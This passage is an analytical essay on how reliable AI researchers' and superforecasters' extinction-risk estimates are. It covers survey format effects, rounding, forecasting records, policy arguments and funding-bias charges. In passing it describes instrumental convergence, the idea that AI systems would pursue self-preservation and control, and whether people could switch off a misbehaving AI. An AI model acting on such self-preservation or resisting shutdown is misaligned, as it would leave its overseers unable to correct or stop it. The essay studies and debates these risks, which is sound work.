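| Risk by 2100 | Median, asked as a percentage | Median, asked as "1-in-X" | Second answer smaller by a factor of |
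|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2 percent chance of extinction equals 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance equals about 270. If the ESPAI median of 5 percent shrank by the same factor, it would become 1 in 12 million.

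In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says the result should make people more cautious about the experts' figures too, since the public's first answers were so similar to them. He also recalls Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, telling a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about AI and then putting the chance of extinction at about 15 percent. She apparently meant that extinction was unlikely.

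The 1 in 30 million figure may not be what people really believe, because the organisers changed both the format and the examples at once, and either change could have caused the drop. When the organisers later removed the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest number left. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything on your list", so the probability they gave depended on which examples the organisers had listed.

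A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested separating the two causes by showing one group rare events expressed as percentages and another group everyday events expressed as odds, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the "1-in-X" format on experts or superforecasters. Grace wrote in 2025 that she knew of only one observation of the effect. In the comments on the announcement, an employee of the institute guessed that experts would be less susceptible because most already had views on the subject. Another commenter replied, correctly, that the effect could be much weaker among experts and still be huge. A drop of only three orders of magnitude would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20,000.

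The superforecasters in the tournament provide some indirect evidence. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.01 percent from engineered pathogens, 0.074 percent from nuclear war and 0.38 percent from AI. They evidently could express small probabilities without being shown an example such as the odds of a lightning strike, and they still put AI well above the other two. AI researchers aren't superforecasters, but they work with probabilities more than most college graduates.

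### Could 5 percent mean almost nothing?

Grace has several replies to the suggestion that respondents type 5 percent when they mean something far smaller. One is that someone who really believes 0.0001 percent but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5.

Respondents could have answered 0 or 1 percent, so they probably weren't rounding a tiny number badly. But they may have had no number in mind, only a feeling that the outcome was very unlikely, and picked a figure that sounded small. The college graduates could also have answered 0 or 1 percent, yet their median for extinction from any cause was 5 percent at first and 1 in 15 million later.

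In her better reply, Grace points out that many respondents gave numbers like 10 or 50 percent. Even if people who answer 5 percent really mean less than 1, it's implausible that somebody who types 50 means one in a million. She adds that it would be odd if many people really put the risk above 10 percent and hardly any put it around 5.

A field could be split between people who take the idea seriously and people who dismiss it, though that would be odd. The median is therefore less secure than the high answers. If everyone who answered below 25 percent in 2024 actually meant zero, the median would be zero, but the 26 percent of respondents who gave 25 percent or more would remain, and the mean would still be at least 6.5 percent. To dismiss those answers as well, a skeptic would have to argue that people also say "25 percent" or "50 percent" when they mean a negligible risk. Khan's 15 percent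 suggests that people can mean this by answers well above zero, but probably not by answers as high as 25 percent.

Grace also points out that nobody has shown the "1-in-X" answers to be more reliable than ordinary percentages. Karger agrees that this is unknown. His colleague Pavel Atanasov has been leading a separate experiment on rare events, in which the researchers can check answers against real frequencies. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger wasn't sure those results would hold up.

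Finally, Grace argues that if the effect were real and lasting, people who think about AI risk for longer should come across other rare events and lower their estimates. In the ESPAI, respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. This is only mild evidence, because worry may have led them to think more about it.

### What round numbers do to the results

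The ESPAI answers show the usual preference for round numbers. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 38 percent gave it at least a 10 percent chance, so 20 percent gave an answer of at least 5 but less than 10. Few people would type 6, 7, 8 or 9, so most of that 20 percent presumably answered exactly 5.

That block of identical answers keeps the median at 5 percent. If respondents are ranked from least to most worried, the block runs from the 42nd percentile to the 62nd, so several percent of them could change their answers in either direction without moving the median. The share giving at least 10 percent fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, and the median stayed the same. AI Impacts and its defenders sometimes cite the unchanged median as a sign of robustness, but it's weaker evidence than it seems.

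Rounding affects the share of people "at or above 10 percent" differently, because 10 percent is itself a popular answer. Suppose 100 researchers have considered estimates spread evenly between 5 and 15 percent, and each reports the nearest multiple of five. Half of them think the risk is 10 percent or more. But everyone from 7.5 to 12.5 will report 10, so 75 of the reported answers will be at least 10 percent, and only 25 will be more than 10 percent.

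If people round to the nearest popular number, the "at least" figure can only be too high and the "more than" figure can only be too low. The effect in the ESPAI is probably smaller than in this example, since many answers are far from 10. Anyone with the public 2023 data can count how many people typed exactly 10. Until someone does, it's safer to treat "nearly half of respondents said at least 10 percent" as a rough description than as a measurement.

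Still, a rounded answer can express a real but imprecise belief, as when someone thinks a project will take "about ten years." Readers go wrong when they treat the difference between 5 and 10 percent as if the respondents had measured it.

### How well do they know the arguments?

A guess is more credible if the person making it knows the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether AI experts know basic ideas in AI safety research. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the project. About 10 percent (111) responded. Two thirds of them were academics and 9 percent were safety researchers.

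One of the ideas was "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Many arguments for why AI could be dangerous depend on it. Only 21 percent of respondents said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and the other 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent "had heard of" the term, but the detailed results don't support that.

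Dietterich is probably right that most respondents to a survey like the ESPAI don't base their answers on a detailed analysis. Many people who publish on machine learning have evidently read little of the literature on its extreme risks. A researcher can still worry about losing control of AI without knowing the technical term, and 51 percent of Field's respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

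Respondents who knew less about AI safety concepts tended to worry less. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. The difference was more striking for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with the term, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But only around 25 respondents were familiar with it, so the 15 percent is about four people.

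The safety researchers may also account for part of the pattern. They knew the terms, they were far more worried than the academics, and Field had recruited most of them through a fellowship for people who work on AI risk. About ten such people in a sample of 111 could produce a weak correlation almost by themselves. The direction of cause is also unclear. Reading about AI risk might make people worry, or people who find the idea silly might not bother to read about it.

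None of this supports skeptics who argue that the ESPAI estimates are too high. If ignorance of the arguments had inflated the estimates, researchers who knew the arguments should have been less worried, but they were not.

Field also ran a small experiment. Each respondent rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four randomly assigned short texts, and rated the statements again. The texts included an excerpt by Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. If respondents had no real opinions, a persuasive text should have changed their ratings more. The test was weak, though, because only 87 people got past the reading, and they had given their first ratings just a few minutes earlier, which may have made them reluctant to contradict themselves.

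### What happened after months of discussion

The tournament is a much longer test of how careful thought affects these estimates. Participants wrote out their reasoning, read each other's arguments and could win cash prizes for useful explanations. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, six times as long as an ESPAI respondent spends on the whole survey.

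During the tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris not to put too much weight on the experts' change. It just passed a conventional test of statistical significance, and that test assumes the forecasts were independent, although the participants had been talking to each other. News about AI safety during the tournament may have reassured the experts. Another comment on the announcement gives the dropout rate as 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters, so the experts' median could also have fallen partly because of who left.

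Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. They think this makes sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and risked little embarrassment because nobody will know the answer for decades. If so, extra time would mostly have given people better arguments for their original guess.

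Some of the discussion was also poor. Participants complained of hastily written notes and of waiting more than a week for feedback, and one remembered people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. The institute later tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half not. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the unworried group put it at 0.1 percent. The two groups barely converged, even though participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well.

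Much of their disagreement turned out to be about timing. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and a somewhat broader set of disasters, the unworried group put the probability at 30 percent and the worried group at 40. So a person can think hard about AI, consider the risk this century negligible and still give a high answer to a question with no deadline, like the general version in the ESPAI.

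These studies are evidence against the idea that careful thought would reduce AI researchers' estimates to almost nothing, though they don't show that the quick answers are accurate. Months of thought halved the experts' median estimate, whereas the new question format had reduced the public's by a factor of 600,000. Karger said researchers don't yet know whether quick estimates of rare events are any less accurate than considered ones.

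### What a guess can show

Grace gives two reasons for collecting guesses anyway. First, people used to say that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would be reassuring if true, and even a rough survey can refute it. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future when they decide to speed up or regulate a technology, and she would rather they heard from many fairly well-informed people than relied on the unstated hunch of whoever is in charge.

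Even if 5 percent isn't taken literally, the surveys support the claim that many researchers don't rule out a catastrophe. A quarter of the 2024 respondents answered 25 percent or more, which is hard to read as a clumsy way of saying "never". Answers that don't involve probabilities also support the claim. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent also thought such risks are generally overstated.

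Someone who multiplies 5 percent by the world's population to decide how much to spend on AI safety is treating a quick, rounded answer as a measurement of the risk, and the "1-in-X" experiment shows how large the error could be. Grace recommends responding to the numbers with urgent, dedicated analysis rather than acting on the exact figures.

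## Does it matter that AI researchers are not expert forecasters?

AI researchers' quick guesses would deserve more trust if their earlier forecasts had been right, but Émile Torres told New Scientist in January 2024 that surveys of AI experts have a poor record. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, told the university's news service in January 2026 that computer scientists often judge the social and political effects of technology badly because they concentrate on its mechanisms. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from AI well enough to guide government policy.

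The ESPAI's organizers concede much of this. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may also lack knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Katja Grace lists "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions first among the survey's weaknesses. She adds that the average respondent must be fairly inaccurate, given how much the answers vary, but that the group's combined judgement could still be good.

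The dispute is therefore about what the public should conclude, which depends partly on whether researchers' past forecasts exaggerated.

### Predictions since the 1950s

The best-known evidence of a poor record is *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They examined 95 predictions, going back to around 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions varied widely, and more than a third put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts.

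The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. In 2016, Grace pointed out that the public dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached a prediction, for example by relying on expert authority. By her account, they agreed this was an error. The other findings don't depend on that column.

Many of the early predictions were far too optimistic. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. This part of the record supports the skeptics most, since people who expect AI too soon may also overestimate its dangers. But the people in the dataset had chosen to publish a prediction, and those who expect nothing to happen for a century rarely write about it. The ESPAI surveys a fixed list of people, which should reduce that bias.

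The ESPAI forecasts don't very closely follow the old pattern, in which HLMI is always about 20 years away. Respondents in 2016 gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within about 45 years. That fell to 38 years in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The last two are within the suspicious range of 15 to 25 years, but the expected date also moved earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Under the old pattern, it would have moved later.

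### ESPAI forecasts that have come due

Some of the ESPAI's narrower forecasts can now be compared with events. The table shows the year by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance that each task would be "feasible". In the survey, this means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do the task within a year if it chose to.

| Task | Round | Forecast | What happened | Error |
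|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the AP US History exam, which includes essays | About 3 years too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, when the best human score was 90 | About 25 years too late |
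| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | No robot could do this in 2022, and the first convincing demonstrations, from 2024 on, were slow | Too early |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model without human help | 2023 | By 2028 | In December 2025, Hugging Face published a guide to having Anthropic's Claude do this on request | At least 2 years too late |

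The companies that built the systems reported two of these results themselves, and DeepSeek's model took the Putnam after the contest was over, but these caveats can't explain a 25-year error.

One event happening before its forecast date doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the date marks a 50% chance and the event should come early half the time. A fair test needs many tasks, and these four examples aren't a random sample. Still, the errors fit a pattern found elsewhere in the survey. Respondents underestimated how quickly AI would progress in writing, programming and mathematics, and overestimated how quickly robots would learn physical work.

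The respondents' later revisions are harder to interpret. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later forecast dates in the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and three had earlier ones. This suggests that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about most tasks, although part of the apparent delay is an artefact of the method. AI Impacts kept tasks on the list even if machines could arguably do them already, and it fits curves that start on the date of the survey. A task that machines had mastered in 2020 would therefore still get a date after 2023.

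One of the three must be the bestselling novel. In 2016, respondents expected AI to be able to write a New York Times bestseller by 2049. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reports that the 2023 respondents expected this in about seven years, or around 2030. Torres is right, at least, that forecasts that shift by 19 years between rounds are poor guides to when something will happen.

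None of these tasks tests the answers about catastrophe. But the record is evidence against the skeptical argument that researchers are enthusiasts who always overestimate what AI will soon be able to do. Simon's generation did, but recent respondents have more often been surprised by how fast software improved.

### Are superforecasters any better?

If researchers forecast badly, the public might do better to listen to superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who gives any weight to extinction estimates should prefer superforecasters' estimates, because earlier research found that people trained in forecasting outperform specialists.

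Superforecasters have had as much trouble as AI researchers in predicting AI progress, and sometimes more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment that the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which several groups predicted how AI systems would score on standard tests. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected the best system to solve about 13 percent of MATH, a set of competition math problems, by mid-2022. The best system solved 50 percent. In the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

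The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a later and broader check, compares 169 participants' forecasts from the 2022 tournament with the outcomes of 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, on subjects from climate to AI. Overall, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did better than members of the public. There is therefore little reason to prefer superforecasters' view of AI on general skill alone.

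Superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI progress in particular. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given about a 21 percent chance of AI systems scoring as high as they did on the MATH benchmark, while superforecasters had given about 9 percent. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the experts had given an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Both groups were badly surprised, so the experts' better result isn't very impressive.

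The Forecasting Research Institute has since found the same kind of error in a new panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the institute concluded that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

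Superforecasters were the group most doubtful about AI progress in 2022, but they may have learned from that. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, earlier than the median expert, who said 2030, and the median member of the public, who said 2037.

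### Who is right about extinction?

The tournament's participants also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report the final medians, with ranges showing how much each median could vary by chance.

| Group | Median | 95 percent range for the median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
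| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |

The AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk is about eight times the superforecasters'. The test scores can't settle which is closer to the truth, because a forecast about a mathematics test is mostly a forecast of how fast AI improves. Extinction also depends on whether powerful systems would act against people, whether anyone could stop them, and what governments and companies do in the meantime, and someone who correctly predicts the speed of progress can still be wrong about these.

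Waiting until 2100 won't do much to show which forecasts were better either. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare them. A forecaster who put the risk at 0.38 percent gave survival a 99.62 percent chance, and one who put it at 3 percent gave survival a 97 percent chance. Survival would therefore favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.03, which is almost no evidence.

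The table gives some evidence against Mueller's complaint that computer scientists exaggerate the danger because they focus narrowly on machines. If he were right, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics should have given much lower figures, since their work involves governments, accidents and institutions. Their median was 2 percent, close to the AI experts' 3 percent. But people who study catastrophes may overestimate them for other reasons, and the superforecasters, who come from many backgrounds, gave a far lower number.

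Mueller sets out his fuller case in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy. He argues that society shapes how far AI can go, through copyright law, medical regulators and other institutions, and he's right that a computer science degree doesn't teach anyone how those work. But his case for not worrying includes technical claims. He told Georgia Tech that programmers can fix a machine that does something wrong, and that the laws of physics would prevent an all-powerful AI. AI researchers disagree about whether programmers could always correct a very capable system, and his expertise in public policy doesn't settle the question. Hardly anyone has both the technical and the institutional knowledge needed to judge the risk.

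### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The most developed version of the objection would apply even if AI researchers forecast as well as anyone else. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) begin by saying that a probability has no authority on its own. If they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. They see three ways a forecaster could convince a skeptic, and argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

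Forecasters can estimate a risk from similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have proposed reference classes for AI, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that no reference class is perfect and that AI differs from other forecasting problems in degree.

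A forecaster can also calculate the answer from a model. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know from physics how the frequency falls as the size rises. AI has no comparable theory. Grace and colleagues list several models of when human-level or transformative AI will arrive, with median answers ranging from 2052 to later than the year 3000. Those models only predict dates, but if they differ this much, a model of what happens afterwards is unlikely to be much use.

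That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster could justify with a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor think track records can't help, partly because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and partly because mistakes about rare events barely affect ordinary scores. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. With one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster had the better score, and with another rule, about a trillion.

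Those huge numbers depend on mixing rare events with ordinary ones and giving the two forecasters different questions. Testing rare events separately is much easier. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because accurate forecasts would have just under a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of producing that result. A test like this can catch a person who habitually says 1 percent when the true chance is one in a million. But a good score on other rare events would still leave doubt about whether the skill carries over to AI.

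Narayanan and Kapoor argue that combining many people's guesses doesn't make them reliable, because most of the forecasters may share the same bias. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply present aggregate numbers from researchers, and they name the AI Impacts survey as an example of aggregation. The forecasters may well share a bias, but the claim that it is towards alarm needs separate evidence.

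Some skeptics give three reasons to expect estimates of catastrophic risk to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they may find it easier to imagine a terrible change. Forecasting also attracts people who already worry about extinction. Finally, one popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster may play safe and report a number at the high end of the range they find plausible.

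The scoring penalty for answering zero can't have affected the ESPAI, because nobody scores its respondents. The argument about who enters the field is more plausible, but the bias could also run the other way. Someone who thought AI had a good chance of killing everyone might well choose another career, and someone whose salary depends on building AI has a motive to believe it's safe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find these reasons less persuasive, and leave them out of the discussion because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictive policies.

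### Which way does unreliability point?

People who agree that the numbers are guesses still disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Hinton's own guess is 10 to 20 percent. Yann LeCun also calls any estimate a wild guess, but says doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

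If the researchers' answers were worthless, readers should go back to whatever they believed before seeing the surveys. Their estimate of the risk could be low, but the surveys' unreliability can't be the reason for it. Someone who says "the experts are only guessing, so the risk is tiny" needs a separate argument that the risk is tiny.

Uncertainty about a risk can raise its average estimate, which is the number that matters for a decision. Suppose someone thinks that the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 0.3 percent, but the average is 2.8 percent, because the highest value contributes far more than the other three together. Adding 0.001 and 0.0001 percent as equally likely possibilities only lowers the average to about 1.9 percent.

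The skeptics' best reply is to dispute the highest estimate, 10 percent. Without it, the average of the original list falls to 0.37 percent, so the average depends heavily on whether there is a good reason to include it. If respondents are only guessing, surveys can't provide that reason. It would have to come from arguments about how AI systems behave, which Narayanan and Kapoor already want the discussion to focus on.

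The forecasting record is of little help in judging whether the researchers' risk estimates are too high or too low. Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, and faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. But the researchers might equally have underestimated future progress on safety.

### Can policy do without a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that unreliable forecasts don't make the risk low, but they conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers at all. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't one. Their example is a ban on the open release of AI models, which would burden companies and users because of a speculative danger. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk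 is negligible.

Grace replies that governments act on some guess about the future anyway. For example, suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and reduce the chance of human extinction by a tenth. If a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, the rule is worth its cost when the chance of extinction is above 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percent. A government that believes the rule would work but rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk is lower than that.

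The AI experts' median of 3 percent and the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent are both far above that threshold, so for this rule it doesn't matter which group is right. If the rule cost $10 trillion instead, the threshold would be 1.25 percent, and only the experts' median would be above it. The estimates are therefore least useful for drastic policies, which are the ones people argue about most.

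Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because a large enough catastrophe can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. The comparison applies best to calculations that include all the lives that might ever exist. It is weaker when the estimated risk is 1 percent and only people alive today are counted. That is closer to how governments think about dams and nuclear power stations, though engineers have data on those.

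Their own essay also contains an unsupported forecast. It says that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase" existential risk, but leaves the argument for another essay. A reader asked in the comments whether, given the uncertainty, governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk turned out to be high. That's a fair question, because a policy that suits a range of estimates has to suit the highest ones too.

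The part of the objection that holds up is about who has to justify their actions. Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden falls on those who would restrict AI, since restriction takes away freedom. Someone who worries about extinction would say it falls on the AI companies, since they expose everyone else to a danger without asking. Better forecasts wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about political principle.

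Another reader of the essay raised a further difficulty with using forecasts to choose policy. Astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their products more controllable as part of ordinary development, and respondents have to guess how much companies and governments will do. A commenter on Hanania's article pointed out that some people may give a low number because they expect governments to regulate AI, so a government that cited that number as a reason not to regulate would remove the basis for it.

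### What outsiders can do when experts disagree

Richard Hanania objects that outsiders have no expert consensus to trust on this subject because the experts' answers vary widely. He cites the 2024 ESPAI, where the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 percent, and an older chart of experts' estimates of extinction by 2100, which run from 0.1 to 100 percent.

His complaint is fair if the layperson wants to know the probability. The ESPAI does not scientifically establish a 10 percent chance of disaster. Some of the spread in answers may come from the vagueness of "disempowerment" and the lack of a deadline. If so, respondents disagree less than it appears, but the median is also harder to interpret.

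Experts in this field are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts about AI came from disagreement between people, and the other half from uncertainty within each person's own forecast. Even if the experts settled all their differences, much of the uncertainty would remain. The questions were mostly about AI's progress and effects, and extinction is unlikely to be easier to forecast.

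A layperson may not need a consensus on the probability. If four mushroom pickers put the chance that a mushroom is deadly at 1, 5, 10 and 25 percent, nobody should eat it, even though the estimates differ enormously. One of Hanania's readers similarly argued that chances of 2 and 17 percent call for very similar policies, because either way the aim would be to make the risk many times smaller.

The mushroom comparison makes the decision look easier than it is, because skipping a mushroom means giving up almost nothing, while giving up advanced AI could mean giving up new medicines and a great deal of wealth. Under the assumptions used above, an estimate of 1 percent justifies the $100 billion rule but not the $10 trillion one, while an estimate of 10 percent justifies both. The spread of estimates in the ESPAI is therefore a good reason for outsiders to doubt claims of expert backing for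 a very expensive policy. It's a much weaker reason to reject cheap precautions, because even the 25th-percentile estimate was high enough to justify them.

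## Are the numbers a product of hype, funding or a wish for regulation?

People who can't judge the estimates can still ask who gains from them, and skeptics have made two such accusations. The first is that the survey organisers already believed AI might destroy humanity and got the answers they were looking for. The second is that the AI industry spreads fear to advertise its products or to win rules that shut out smaller rivals.

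### Who paid for the surveys

In their paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace and colleagues name two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of its members prioritize preventing human extinction.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt published a longer list of AI Impacts' financial ties in Techdirt in spring 2023, when she was criticizing the 2022 survey. MIRI, the institute known for its warnings about AI, was AI Impacts' fiscal sponsor, which meant it held money that donors had earmarked for the project. AI Impacts also received money from effective-altruist funds and from Fathom Radiant, a company developing hardware for very large neural networks. Earlier supporters included Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, whose biggest donor was Elon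 Musk.

In June 2022, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also pledged up to $250,000 for a repeat of the 2016 survey. FTX went bankrupt that November and the money never came. By then, AI Impacts had run the survey and published the first results, so the organisers did that work expecting FTX to pay them.

Weiss-Blatt also quoted the staff. Katja Grace had written that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity", one colleague called himself an aspiring effective altruist, and another had spent years at MIRI. Weiss-Blatt compared them to the anti-vaccine activist Robert F. Kennedy Jr. researching vaccine safety, with "the same inherent bias".

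In early 2024, Scientific American reported a similar suspicion that effective altruism had influenced how the 2023 survey framed its extinction questions. In March 2026, O'Donovan and colleagues also noted that the series comes from an organisation that focuses on existential risk. All these critics were talking about the survey itself.

The skeptics have the basic facts right, and they could have cited more evidence that AI Impacts is not a neutral polling firm. The 2023 paper's long acknowledgments include Alexander Berger, who heads Open Philanthropy; Jaan Tallinn, who is closely involved with the Survival and Flourishing Fund; and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. The paper doesn't specify how they helped, and the list also includes people from outside the movement, such as the statistician Nate Silver. On its page for the 2024 results, AI Impacts links to a blog post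 called "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes".

### Grace's reply

Grace answered the charge about funding in the AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025. She agrees that it's reasonable to ask where researchers get their money, but she'd be surprised if it mattered here. She says funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little incentive to please anyone, let alone by doing something dishonourable. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, and she argues that it would be weird to pay $100,000 to reduce nonresponse bias and then be socially obliged to create it.

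Grace is an interested party, so her account of her own motives is weak evidence. Her first argument also doesn't address the more likely problem. If this work is easy to fund because effective altruists care about extinction, they will tend to fund people who already share that concern. Without trying to please anyone, those people can sincerely write a question that seems natural to them but loaded to someone else.

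The payments to respondents are better evidence that the organisers weren't seeking alarming answers, because they cost money and attract people who don't care about the subject. An organiser who wanted alarming answers could have saved the money and relied on the enthusiasts. Grace admits that someone who only wanted to look unbiased might also offer visible payments. Payments also don't remove any bias caused by the wording of the questions.

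She had offered Scientific American a different defence, saying she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI driving humanity extinct. Someone who knows the opposing case well is probably less likely to write a leading question by accident. She also said that her colleagues' beliefs are "more all over the place than people think", a claim outsiders can't easily check.

### Where the organisers' beliefs could show

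Organizers' beliefs can bias a survey's results only if somebody invites an unrepresentative group, asks leading questions, tampers with the data or reports the results selectively. AI Impacts' rule for invitations leaves little room to favour people with particular views. Tests of the wording so far haven't found that it greatly inflates the answers, though some important tests are still missing.

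Tampering looks unlikely. AI Impacts released the anonymised answers, and Weiss-Blatt, who analysed the 2022 file for her article, raised many objections but reported no sign of altered data. She also wrote that the survey's absence from peer-reviewed journals was no coincidence. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had already published the 2016 round, and in October 2025 it published the 2022 and 2023 rounds together. Reviewers miss many biases, but she was wrong to suggest that the work couldn't pass peer review.

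The organisers' opinions are easiest to see in how they reported the results. AI Impacts subtitled the 2024 results "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which shows a belief that readers should worry. One passage in the 2023 paper has between 41 and 51 percent of respondents giving the catastrophe a "greater than 10%" chance, while the abstract and the chart use "at least". Since 10 is such a popular answer, the difference could be large. Like the apparent mix-up of 41 and 71 percent elsewhere in the paper, this slip makes respondents look more worried than they were. Both errors contradict other figures in the same paper, so they look more like carelessness than design, but a skeptic can fairly point out that they err in the same direction.

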